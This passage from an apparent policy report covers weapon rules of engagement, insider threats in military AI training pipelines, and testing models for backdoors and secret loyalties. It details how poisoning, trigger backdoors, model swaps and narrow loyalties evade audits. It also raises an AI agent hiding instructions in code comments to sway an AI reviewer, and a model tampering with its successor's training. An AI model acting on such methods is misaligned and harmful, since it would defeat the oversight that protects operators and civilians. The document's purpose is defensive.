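Navies have used rules of this kind for decades. Crews on American destroyers enter if-then rules, called doctrine statements, into the Aegis combat system. For example, if an unidentified aircraft is within a certain range and approaching above a certain speed, the system might alert an operator or engage the aircraft automatically. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ship manuals, describes crews inserting doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. The officers responsible for the ship can therefore adapt the rules to the waters they are in.

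A cautious setting can also be fatal. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a hypothetical destroyer in the South China Sea whose Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire, which Montgomery calls standard operating procedure for a peacetime navy. When the crew sound the alarm, they have less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit the ship. The scenario shows why navies want an automatic mode and why somebody has to decide beforehand when to use it.

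Patriot offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, thinks this approach was poorly suited to the crowded airspace lower down, where a system has many more chances to misidentify something.

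On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

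Under the criteria, silence from an aircraft's identification transponder also counted as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used to check. Missing data therefore made the aircraft look more like a target, whereas the harbour file has the opposite default.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but thought the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Both findings can be true, which is rather worrying because a crew that follows a bad rule correctly gives nobody a reason to review it.

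After the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any engagement. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

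The reviews differed over how much to blame the crews. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation attributed the F/A-18 loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the officers' skill at tracking other aircraft.

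The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, focused more on the system. It found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. At the board's ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile, a false-identification rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about four wrongful engagements for every real missile. Patriot did much better than that, but the two friendly aircraft it shot down still made up 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

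The board wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Formal control may not be enough. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot, according to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021). In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If so, a line in the harbour file that gives the operator 20 seconds to veto gives little real control unless the operator has another source of information and has practised disagreeing with the software.

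People still limited the damage because they could stop the system once they saw that something was wrong. CNAS argues that without them, the conditions that led to the Tornado loss might well have recurred. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

### Machine-readable rules and language models

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) tries to state such rules in general form, as a list of switching rules for autonomous weapons. One blocks any attack that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. Another leaves the decision to a human operator when an attack is merely "not forbidden", and others deal with surrender, capture and mistaken attacks. This is a sensible way to separate permissions from reserved decisions. But the list also has a "Gotcha" rule, under which a weapon attacks once it has determined from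 a target's characteristics and behaviour that the target is hostile. The rule depends on recognising hostile intent but does not solve the problem of how to do so.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a legal officer review rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans as clauses that a machine then executes. For some classes of engagement, several officers would each have a separate electronic interlock, and the weapon could fire only if all of them allowed it. This would protect against a single compromised component, but it would help less with a mistake like the one in the Tornado case if all the officers relied on the same wrong classification. The proposal is largely untested for weapons, since its mission-plan example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

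A language model can read a rule as a lawyer wrote it, including terms like "hostile intent", which makes it useful for drafting. It could propose configuration fields, invent difficult scenarios and look for rules that contradict each other, and people could check its work without time pressure. Letting it apply the written rule to live contacts is much riskier, because nobody could say what limit it had used to judge proportionality, and a slightly different wording of the sensor report might change its answer.

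Retraining adds another difficulty because it may change how the model interprets a rule whose text has not changed. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, notes that legal scholars are debating whether AI decision-support systems need a new legal review when the model is updated, retrained or replaced. They clearly should have one if the model interprets the rules of engagement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which would also support requiring a new review.

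The Cove also suggests a script for legal officers who must advise on an AI recommendation within seconds. Its first question is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the force holds, "independent of the AI". A model that both identifies the target and interprets the rule would make that question very hard to answer.

### Code, configuration and prompts

The same limit can be written into the program, a configuration file or a system prompt, but it will be more secure in some of these places than in others.

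| Where the rule is | How reliably it binds | Who can change it | How easily a change could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded in the program | Applies every time, if the inputs are right | Developers, in a new release | Fairly easily, because few people read the code, though many handle the release |
| Configuration file | As reliably as the program that reads it | Anyone with write access, perhaps in minutes | Easily if nobody compares it with the signed version, and hardly at all if somebody does |
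| System prompt | Usually, but the model may misread it or fail to follow it | Whoever hosts the model, at once | Very easily if a supplier hosts it, and even a visible change has effects that are hard to predict |

Hard-coding is the most dependable of the three, but code can also be faulty, as it was in Patriot's 1991 clock error. Configuration files can fail without warning when the program doesn't recognize a field. If a technician types "colateral limit", a well-written program rejects the whole file, but a badly written one may ignore the line and use whatever default a developer chose years ago.

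The best arrangement is probably to set the outer limits in code and the values within them in the configuration file. The harbour boats' program could reject any file that lacks an expiry date or sets the identification threshold below 0.90, which would have stopped the change to 0.85. A system prompt may reasonably make a model more cautious, for instance with an instruction to flag doubtful contacts to the operator, but it should never be the only thing preventing an engagement.

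Putting too much in the code has drawbacks, though. Criteria written for every theatre will not fit any one of them closely, as Patriot's criteria did not fit Iraq, and a force may have to wait months for a release that corrects them.

### Who may change which field

Commanders in the field need to adjust some of these values, because they know the local traffic and headquarters doesn't. Under most rules of engagement they can already be stricter than their orders require, and a configuration file can likewise let them set stricter values.

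| Field | Commander on the scene may | Higher command may | Reserved to civilian authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Shrink it | Enlarge it within the area of operations | Extend it into another country's waters |
| Target class | Remove a class | Add a class of enemy craft | Add the forces of a country not in the conflict |
| Identification threshold | Raise it | Lower it, after new tests | Lower the limit in the code |
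| Collateral limit | Tighten it | Loosen it up to a set ceiling | Raise the ceiling |
| Operator's role | Require approval for every shot | Return to a veto | Remove the operator |
| Expiry | End the rule early | Renew it | Allow a rule with no expiry |
| Approving authority | Nothing | Name a deputy of equal rank | Change which offices must approve |

The last row matters most because anyone who can change the approving authority can eventually change everything else. The operator's role is the next most important, and it should probably be a political decision because it determines whether a person takes part in each use of force.

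Even the right to tighten a rule can do harm. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, allowed the batteries to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The Iraqis happened to fire no more missiles. A traitor on the harbour staff could do the same thing by raising the identification threshold to 0.999 in steps that each look prudent. Headquarters should therefore get an automatic notice of every change, including the cautious ones.

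Commanders can adjust only the fields that designers have given them. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. That claim is too strong for systems that receive regular updates, but it is a good reason for buyers to settle the choice of fields before they sign the contract.

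A force that uses an ally's targeting tool may also get the ally's rules. An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's model and has to ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australian commanders in practice work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. If the configuration file named the country whose rules it encodes, the commander would know which standard applied, but Australia would need the right to replace the file to apply its own rules.

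The policy that a rules file must follow can also change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A rules file should record which version of the policy its lawyer checked it against, so that staff can find every file that needs to be checked again when the policy changes.

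A rule that expires needs a fallback. If the harbour fleet loses contact with headquarters on 14 June, nobody can renew the rule before it lapses at 06:00 the next morning. If the boats then simply hold fire, they leave the port undefended against whoever jammed the radio. To avoid this, the fleet commander and legal adviser can sign a second, narrower rule in advance that takes effect when the first one lapses and allows the boats only to return fire.

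## Dividing duties in the training pipeline

The harbour boats fire only on vessels that the camera model scores at 0.95 or higher as fast attack craft. The commander and the lawyer who sign the rules file can read that number, but the people who train the model determine which vessels reach it. Training has several stages, and a single dishonest person at almost any of them could change what the boats shoot at.

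### What one insider could alter

Engineers begin by selecting data, in this case perhaps 200,000 photographs of vessels. An insider could leave out a neighbouring country's coastguard cutters, so the model never learns to tell them from attack craft. An insider could also tamper with the filters that engineers use to remove faulty or suspicious material. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that someone might swap a filter for a less accurate one, which would let in bad data from any source.

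People then label each photograph with the correct answer. A labeller could mark any attack craft with a yellow stripe on its hull as civilian, which would give an enemy a simple way past the boats. The stripe would be the trigger for a backdoor, and experiments on language models suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to plant one.

The training code feeds the photographs to the model and adjusts its weights after each batch. One added line could switch some labels as the program loads them, and anyone who inspected the stored data would find nothing wrong. The code also applies grading rules, which set how much each kind of mistake counts. If somebody changes the rules so that a missed attack craft counts 100 times as much as a false alarm instead of ten times, the model will probably learn to raise many more false alarms. With a language model, the grading rules reward or penalize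 whole answers, so an insider could reward summaries that leave out a class of vehicle.

During the run, the operator could load an unapproved version of the data or add an hour of training at the end. The training software saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and an insider could replace one with a model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, because these are easier to detect. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model's errors jump compared with earlier checkpoints, whereas a competent swap would leave neither sign.

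An evaluator could drop the tests that the model fails, or give the trainer the test photographs so that the model learns the answers. Whoever releases the model could send out a checkpoint that nobody tested.

### Who makes and who approves

A program can divide this work among five roles so that nobody approves anything they made. The data owner decides what goes into the training set, the trainer writes the training code and runs it, the evaluator tests the resulting model, and the releaser sends the approved model on for signing. The log keeper records what the others do and cannot change data, code or weights.

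| Stage | Who does the work | Who approves it | What the approver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Data owner | Evaluator | Numbers of each vessel type and source, against the previous set |
| Labelling | Labellers who work for the data owner | Evaluator | A random sample, which other people label again without seeing the first answers |
| Training code | Trainer | An engineer from another team | Every changed line |
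| Grading rules | Trainer | An officer from the operating command | Whether the balance between mistakes suits the mission |
| Run | Trainer | Data owner | Hashes of the data, code and settings, against the approved versions |
| Checkpoints | Training software | Log keeper | Each file's hash, against the one logged when the software saved it |
| Evaluation | Evaluator | Releaser | That every planned test has a result |
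| Release | Releaser | Evaluator | That the outgoing file has the same hash as the tested one |

The evaluator and the releaser check each other, so they should come from different offices. The evaluator needs to read the training data, because this makes planted behaviour easier to find, but should not be able to alter it. A program too small to fill all five roles could let the data owner release models too, since the evaluator's tests come between those two jobs. It should never combine the roles of trainer and evaluator, or put anyone in charge of a log that covers their own work.

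Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work on data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands all of them. They admit that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few researchers who still see everything. Those researchers would need the closest watching.

### Two-person integrity

Even when different people control different stages, each person can do harm within their own stage. Two-person integrity reduces that risk for sensitive acts, such as starting a training run or changing the grading rules. The practice comes from protecting nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys.

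In American missile silos, a launch requires two keys so far apart that one person cannot turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The rule also covers maintenance. A US Air Force (2020) instruction requires both members of a team to hold a reliability certification, understand the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance may not team up with someone inside. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they took it. Service members who ignore the mandatory parts of the instruction commit an offence under military law.

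By that standard, a reviewer who approves training code without understanding it doesn't count as a second person.

The instruction also bars people with a certain personnel code from any team that might get access to a nuclear weapon. The code probably marks people who have worked on the Unauthorized Launch Program, since a separate instruction from the US Air Force (2019) limits where those people may serve. Someone who knows how to launch a missile without permission would be dangerous on such a team. For the same reason, engineers who plant backdoors in practice models to test evaluators should probably not also approve training changes.

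Cryptographic keys had weaker protection for a long time. In 1985 the authorities arrested John Walker, a former Navy communications specialist who had sold keys to the Soviet Union. *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns* (Guidry, 1985) reported that a Pentagon commission then found no special eligibility criteria for people who handled cryptographic material. The armed services formally monitored only people with access to nuclear weapons. The commission's report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, recommended that people generally not work alone where Top Secret material was in use, and suggested having two people present whenever staff copied classified documents.

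The US Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* (1994) has a section on two-person integrity for Top Secret keys. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, explains that two authorized people stay together whenever they handle the keys, and that the container has two combination locks, with nobody knowing both combinations. A program could store approved model weights in much the same way.

### The arithmetic of collusion

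Suppose 20 people can approve training changes and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt (an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the true rate). The chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If a change needs only one approval, there is about an 18 per cent chance that a plotter could find someone to approve it.

Requiring a second approval greatly reduces the risk, but by less if any two of the 20 people can approve a change than if two are named. The chance that two named people are both corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If any two can approve, there are 190 possible pairs. The chance that none of the 20 is corrupt is 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8 per cent, and the chance that exactly one is corrupt is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 16.5 per cent. That leaves about 1.7 per cent for two or more, roughly 170 times the figure for the named pair.

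Requiring a third approval reduces the risk to about 0.1 per cent, as does keeping two approvals and cutting the pool from 20 people to five. The smaller pool is cheaper, but it gives an enemy fewer people to identify, and a single illness could delay an urgent fix.

Drawing the reviewers at random also helps. If two of the 20 reviewers are corrupt, a random draw of two picks both only once in 190 times. But an author who can withdraw and resubmit a change gets a new draw each time, and has about a 23 per cent chance of drawing both corrupt reviewers at least once in 50 attempts. Rejected changes should therefore stay on record and go back to the same reviewers.

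All these figures assume that one person being corrupt doesn't make another more likely to be. That assumption doesn't hold when approvers share a superior. If one manager decides both approvers' promotions and can get them to sign, a 1 per cent chance that the manager is corrupt raises the risk for the named pair from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. One of their precedents is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that cut emissions when it detected a test. Several people took part in that deception, so involving more than one person was not enough to prevent it.

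Shared credentials are a more ordinary failure. If an approver lends a colleague his password before going on leave, the colleague can give both approvals. Where everyone does this, the risk rises back to 18 per cent.

Administrators may pose an even greater risk. Suppose three of them can each reset any password or switch off the approval rule. The chance that at least one is corrupt is about 3 per cent, more than the 1.7 per cent the rule was supposed to achieve. Changes to accounts and to the rule should therefore need a second person's approval. Staff also need a way to report suspicions without going through their manager. The commission that studied the Walker case found no formal channel of that kind in the Pentagon and proposed drop boxes, postcards and special telephone lines.

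### A separate organization for nuclear software

The US Air Force deals with the problem of a shared superior by having a different organization check the software. This procedure, called Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, applies to software that can affect the arming, launch or release of a nuclear weapon. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets out the rules. The analysts also look for sabotage, whereas other software reviewers assume that faults are accidental.

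The analysts must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Analysts and developers may not work for the same company. If both groups are in government, they may have no common manager below the head of an agency or the commander of a major command. A developer may not hire a former analyst for the same program until three years or one full release cycle has passed, whichever is longer.

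The analysts write their own tests for sabotage and get most of their tools from the original suppliers instead of from the developers. They keep their methods secret, and their fault reports should not let the developers work out which test found the problem. Finally, they rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered. They report any signs of sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center.

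One weakness is that the program office chooses the analysts, although the Safety Center has to approve the choice. Another is that the independence rules can be hard to apply. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) found that the F-35 program office had trouble interpreting them.

An automated force could not do this for every update. The Air Force manual forbids continuous delivery of nuclear critical software because frequent releases would bypass the independent analysts. But a force could reserve the procedure for the few models that identify targets. This would still leave a large gap, because under the manual all source code, including generated code, should be intelligible and easy to audit, and no one can read a model's weights in that way. The analysts would have to inspect the data, the training code and the model's behaviour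 instead.

### Records and repeatable steps

Approvals offer little protection if someone can later replace what was approved. A provenance record guards against this by listing everything that went into a product. For the camera model, it would include the hashes of the photographs, labels, code and starting weights, as well as the settings, the machines and the approvers' names. Software at each stage can then reject any input whose hash differs from the approved one. The code repository can also reject any change that lacks a second person's signature, even if the head of the program wrote it. These checks cannot detect bad contents, such as wrong labels in an approved dataset.

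The log also needs protection from the people whose actions it records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To make this detectable, the log keeper can send the latest hash each day to an outside office, such as the inspector general. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storing training data on write-once drives.

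Nuclear analysts can rebuild a program exactly, but large training runs rarely repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large run spreads its sums over thousands of chips, which may finish in a different order each time, and the differences can grow over many steps. An inspector who repeats the run and gets different weights cannot easily tell whether the cause is rounding or sabotage.

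Saving everything would help, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take two million gigabytes. One compromise is to save the model every thousand steps, which takes 2,000 gigabytes, and log the hash of every batch of data. The evaluator then reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training. The results should closely match the saved versions, though an insider might hide a small change within the permitted difference.

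Small training runs are easier to repeat. A force that retrains the camera model on its own photographs could use a single machine, fix the random choices in advance and make the software add numbers in the same order every time. The run would be slower, but an inspector could reproduce it exactly. The force's own staff also have the most access during this final retraining.

### What model developers have in place

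*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, sets out five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. The report is mainly about theft, and developers have only partly implemented it, according to Banerjee and Aarne. They found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance, and they want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the U.S. standards agency, to write a voluntary one.

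Developers' commitments also seem to concentrate on theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights. This is a form of two-person integrity, but a saboteur may only need to edit a file of labels, which a rule about access to weights might not cover. A military buyer should therefore ask each supplier whether any one person could change the training data, the grading rules or the approval system alone. One person may often be able to, because many of these controls slow engineers down, which Banerjee and Aarne see as an obstacle to their adoption.

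### AI as author and reviewer

Human reviewers now face far more code than they used to. Banerjee and Aarne report that AI generates 25 to 30 per cent of new code at major technology companies, and that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had AI write all his contributions in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main program in May.

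Suppose ten engineers can each review five changes properly in a day. If AI agents submit 300 in a day, the engineers must either give each change a sixth of the attention it needs or approve most of them unread. An AI reviewer could read all 300, and it may well catch more ordinary mistakes than a tired engineer.

However, a copy of the author should not count as the second person. It has the same weights, so it would share any hidden loyalty the author has and would tend to overlook the same mistakes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has compromised the model, there is a 1 per cent chance that both author and reviewer are compromised, just as with the shared superior. Giving the reviewer a different system prompt would not remove the problem.

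A model from another developer is a better choice. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have employees use the models to check each other's work. The models may still share some weaknesses, because developers train on much of the same public text, where an attacker could plant material.

An engineer who tells one agent to write a change and another to approve it has approved his own work, even if the agents come from rival companies. The program should treat him as the author and prevent him from editing the reviewing agent's system prompt. The agent writing the change might also try to influence the reviewing agent by hiding instructions in code comments. Banerjee and Aarne raise the possibility that a model with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training, and a model that writes the training code would have plenty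 of opportunity to do so.

A human reviewer who knowingly approves sabotage also risks a career and perhaps prison, and nothing comparable deters a model. The legal deterrent is uncertain, however. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has tested whether the main American computer crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

The best argument for accepting AI reviewers is that an overworked person who approves everything provides no real check either. A program can avoid overworking its reviewers by reserving them for the changes that matter most. If only 15 of the 300 daily changes affect the data, labels, grading rules, training code, tests or approval system, ten engineers can review those properly and leave the rest to AI. The program has to draw that boundary carefully, since a harmless-looking change elsewhere might alter what the training code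 does. The Air Force manual takes a strict approach, recommending the full cross-check for any component that shares memory with nuclear critical software.

Programs can also measure how well reviewers perform. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known malicious samples to see whether data filters catch them. A test team from outside the program could test code review the same way, by submitting 20 flawed changes a month and counting how many the human and AI reviewers each find. The tests should vary, because a plotter would learn to avoid whatever earlier tests looked for. The team must withdraw any planted change that reviewers miss before the next training run begins.

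## Testing a model for hidden loyalties

Dividing duties makes it harder to plant something in a model, but some bad data will probably still get through, so a force has to test the finished model before releasing it. How hard the testing is depends on what somebody planted.

### From sabotage to loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank planted behaviours roughly from easiest to hardest to find: sabotage, bias, backdoors and hidden loyalties (which most researchers call secret loyalties). Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, bias tilts its answers consistently in one direction, and backdoors need a trigger. A hidden loyalty has a beneficiary, which might be a government, a company or one person.

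| Planted behaviour | Example in the harbour fleet | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The camera model misses more vessels of every kind at dusk | Ordinary accuracy tests |
| Bias | The model that summarizes sensor reports plays down one country's vessels | Running the same report again with the flag changed |
| Backdoor | The camera model ignores attack craft with a yellow stripe | A test that happens to include the stripe |
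| Hidden loyalty | A model that drafts patrol plans favours a certain admiral when a dispute over command arises | Possibly only a test about that admiral and that kind of dispute |

The boundary between the last two rows is blurred. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how many actions they can lead to. A narrow loyalty resembles a backdoor, whereas a model with a broad loyalty would use its own judgement about when and how to help whoever it is loyal to. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and awareness for a broad loyalty, but that models may acquire them in the near future.

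A model that only labels photographs cannot work out what would help an admiral, so testers should look for backdoors in it instead. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest change to an input that would make a model give each possible label. An unusually small change suggests that somebody has built in a trigger, such as a stripe in the image. To evade this method, attackers have since devised triggers that vary from one input to the next. A broad loyalty has no fixed trigger for such a method to find. Testers should therefore use loyalty tests mainly on language models that summarize, plan or write code.

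### Why code review misses it

Code review can't find a hidden loyalty in a model's weights, because nobody can read weights line by line. The program that runs the model can be identical whether or not the model has a hidden loyalty. The training code may also show no sign of the loyalty if it came from the data.

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could put a backdoor into language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed roughly the same however much clean text the training data contained. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a developer's filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as many documents, or about 250,000. That would still be about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a very large model.

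When a force retrains a model on its own material, people can inspect those few hundred thousand photographs or reports far more thoroughly than they could inspect the public internet. But the force still starts from the supplier's model, which was shaped by whatever was in the supplier's data.

Engineers cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against its own bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A force that finds a backdoor should go back to a version of the model from before it appeared and retrain from there.

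### What auditors found from the outside

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find a loyalty when they see only a model's answers. They gave three sizes of the open model Qwen (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) a loyalty to one politician. The model was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. At each size it did so in about 70 per cent of 200 matching conversations. It almost never did so for a different politician or a user without such views.

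The researchers then audited the models with five fixed tests. In one they asked each model about its loyalty, and in another they let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another. They repeated the audit, varying how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty in the fixed tests | Result with Petri |
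|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Also the situation that sets it off | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Also the beneficiary, but not the situation | 0 to 17%, depending on test and model | Scores close to those of clean models |
| Both the beneficiary and the situation | 18% for the middle-sized model | Loyalty appeared in 40 to 50% of conversations |

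The 17 per cent figure means that 5 of 30 answers from one model revealed the loyalty, so an auditor who read all 30 would have had five pieces of evidence. Direct questions that named the politician got at least three revealing answers from each of the three models. Knowing whom to ask about helped the auditors much more than knowing the situation, which did not help on its own.

This is fairly encouraging for defenders, because they can list likely beneficiaries. Someone planting a backdoor can choose almost any trigger, but only a limited number of governments, companies and officials have both a motive and the means to plant a loyalty. However, when Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty data with more ordinary conversations, the models still acted on the loyalty 55 to 65 per cent of the time, but the fixed tests revealed it in at most one answer in 30, even when the auditors knew the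 beneficiary.

False alarms were also a problem. With full knowledge, Petri drew loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 conversations with the smallest loyal model but 70 per cent with its clean version, so a hit pointed, if anything, to a clean model. Testing other names for comparison worked better. With the middle-sized model, the fixed tests got loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the true beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for four other people.

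### What inspectors found in the data

Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor read 100 random transcripts from each training set and rate how worrying they were. When 12.5 per cent of the set was poisoned, the monitor gave seven transcripts its top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When 6.25 per cent was poisoned, three of the five top-rated transcripts were poisoned, and at about 3 per cent, one of the three was.

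These figures measure how often the monitor's alarms were right, not what share of the poisoned transcripts it caught. A random sample of 100 transcripts should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. The counts are too small for a more exact estimate. But inspectors need only one confirmed poisoned transcript to stop a release, and a monitor that reads the whole set instead of 100 transcripts would have many chances to find one.

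The monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless transcripts each time, about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million harmless transcripts would produce about 20,000 false alarms for people to read.

This loyalty was also unusually easy to spot in the data, because its examples openly encouraged political violence. Other researchers have passed on a liking for the United Kingdom through data that looked harmless, and even an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked failed to filter it out. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that liking a country falls far short of covertly planning on its behalf. The paper also predicts that a broad loyalty would need much more data than a simple backdoor, which would give inspectors more to find. Lamerton and Roger's results fit this prediction, since a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked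 every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to the weights can also examine a model's internals. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoored models with probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity. Researchers do not yet know whether probes would also work on models trained to deceive.

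Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, the broadest comparison of methods so far. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5 per cent of the time. The best method that worked from outside the model, which tried many different openings and let the model continue the text, raised this to 58 per cent.

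Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. They raised the investigator's success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the harder ones, partly because the investigator followed misleading clues. Every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find.

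A newer method looks more promising for a force that holds the model's weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes briefly retraining a copy of the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, while letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it faster than a clean one. The method distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the clean model they came from, using examples that were merely related to the planted behaviours.

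However, the Russian loyalty was not among the seven. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also can't reveal what triggers a behaviour. Auditors must already suspect a behaviour to write the examples, so the method, like direct questions, works best when they have a good list of suspicions.

### What a clean result is worth

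Suppose 1 per cent of models have a hidden loyalty and a test catches 10 per cent of those, with no false alarms. Both figures are invented. Out of 1,000 models, ten are disloyal and the test catches one. The other 999 pass, and nine of them are disloyal:

9 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.9 per cent

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of having a hidden loyalty, passing a test that catches one in ten such models lowers that chance to 0.9 per cent, which is hardly worth reporting. Passing a test that catches nine in ten would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

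False alarms make a positive result less reliable. If the first test also flagged 5 per cent of clean models, it would flag about 50 of them along with the one disloyal model. A flagged model would then have only about a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, which is a good reason to investigate it but weak grounds for accusing its supplier.

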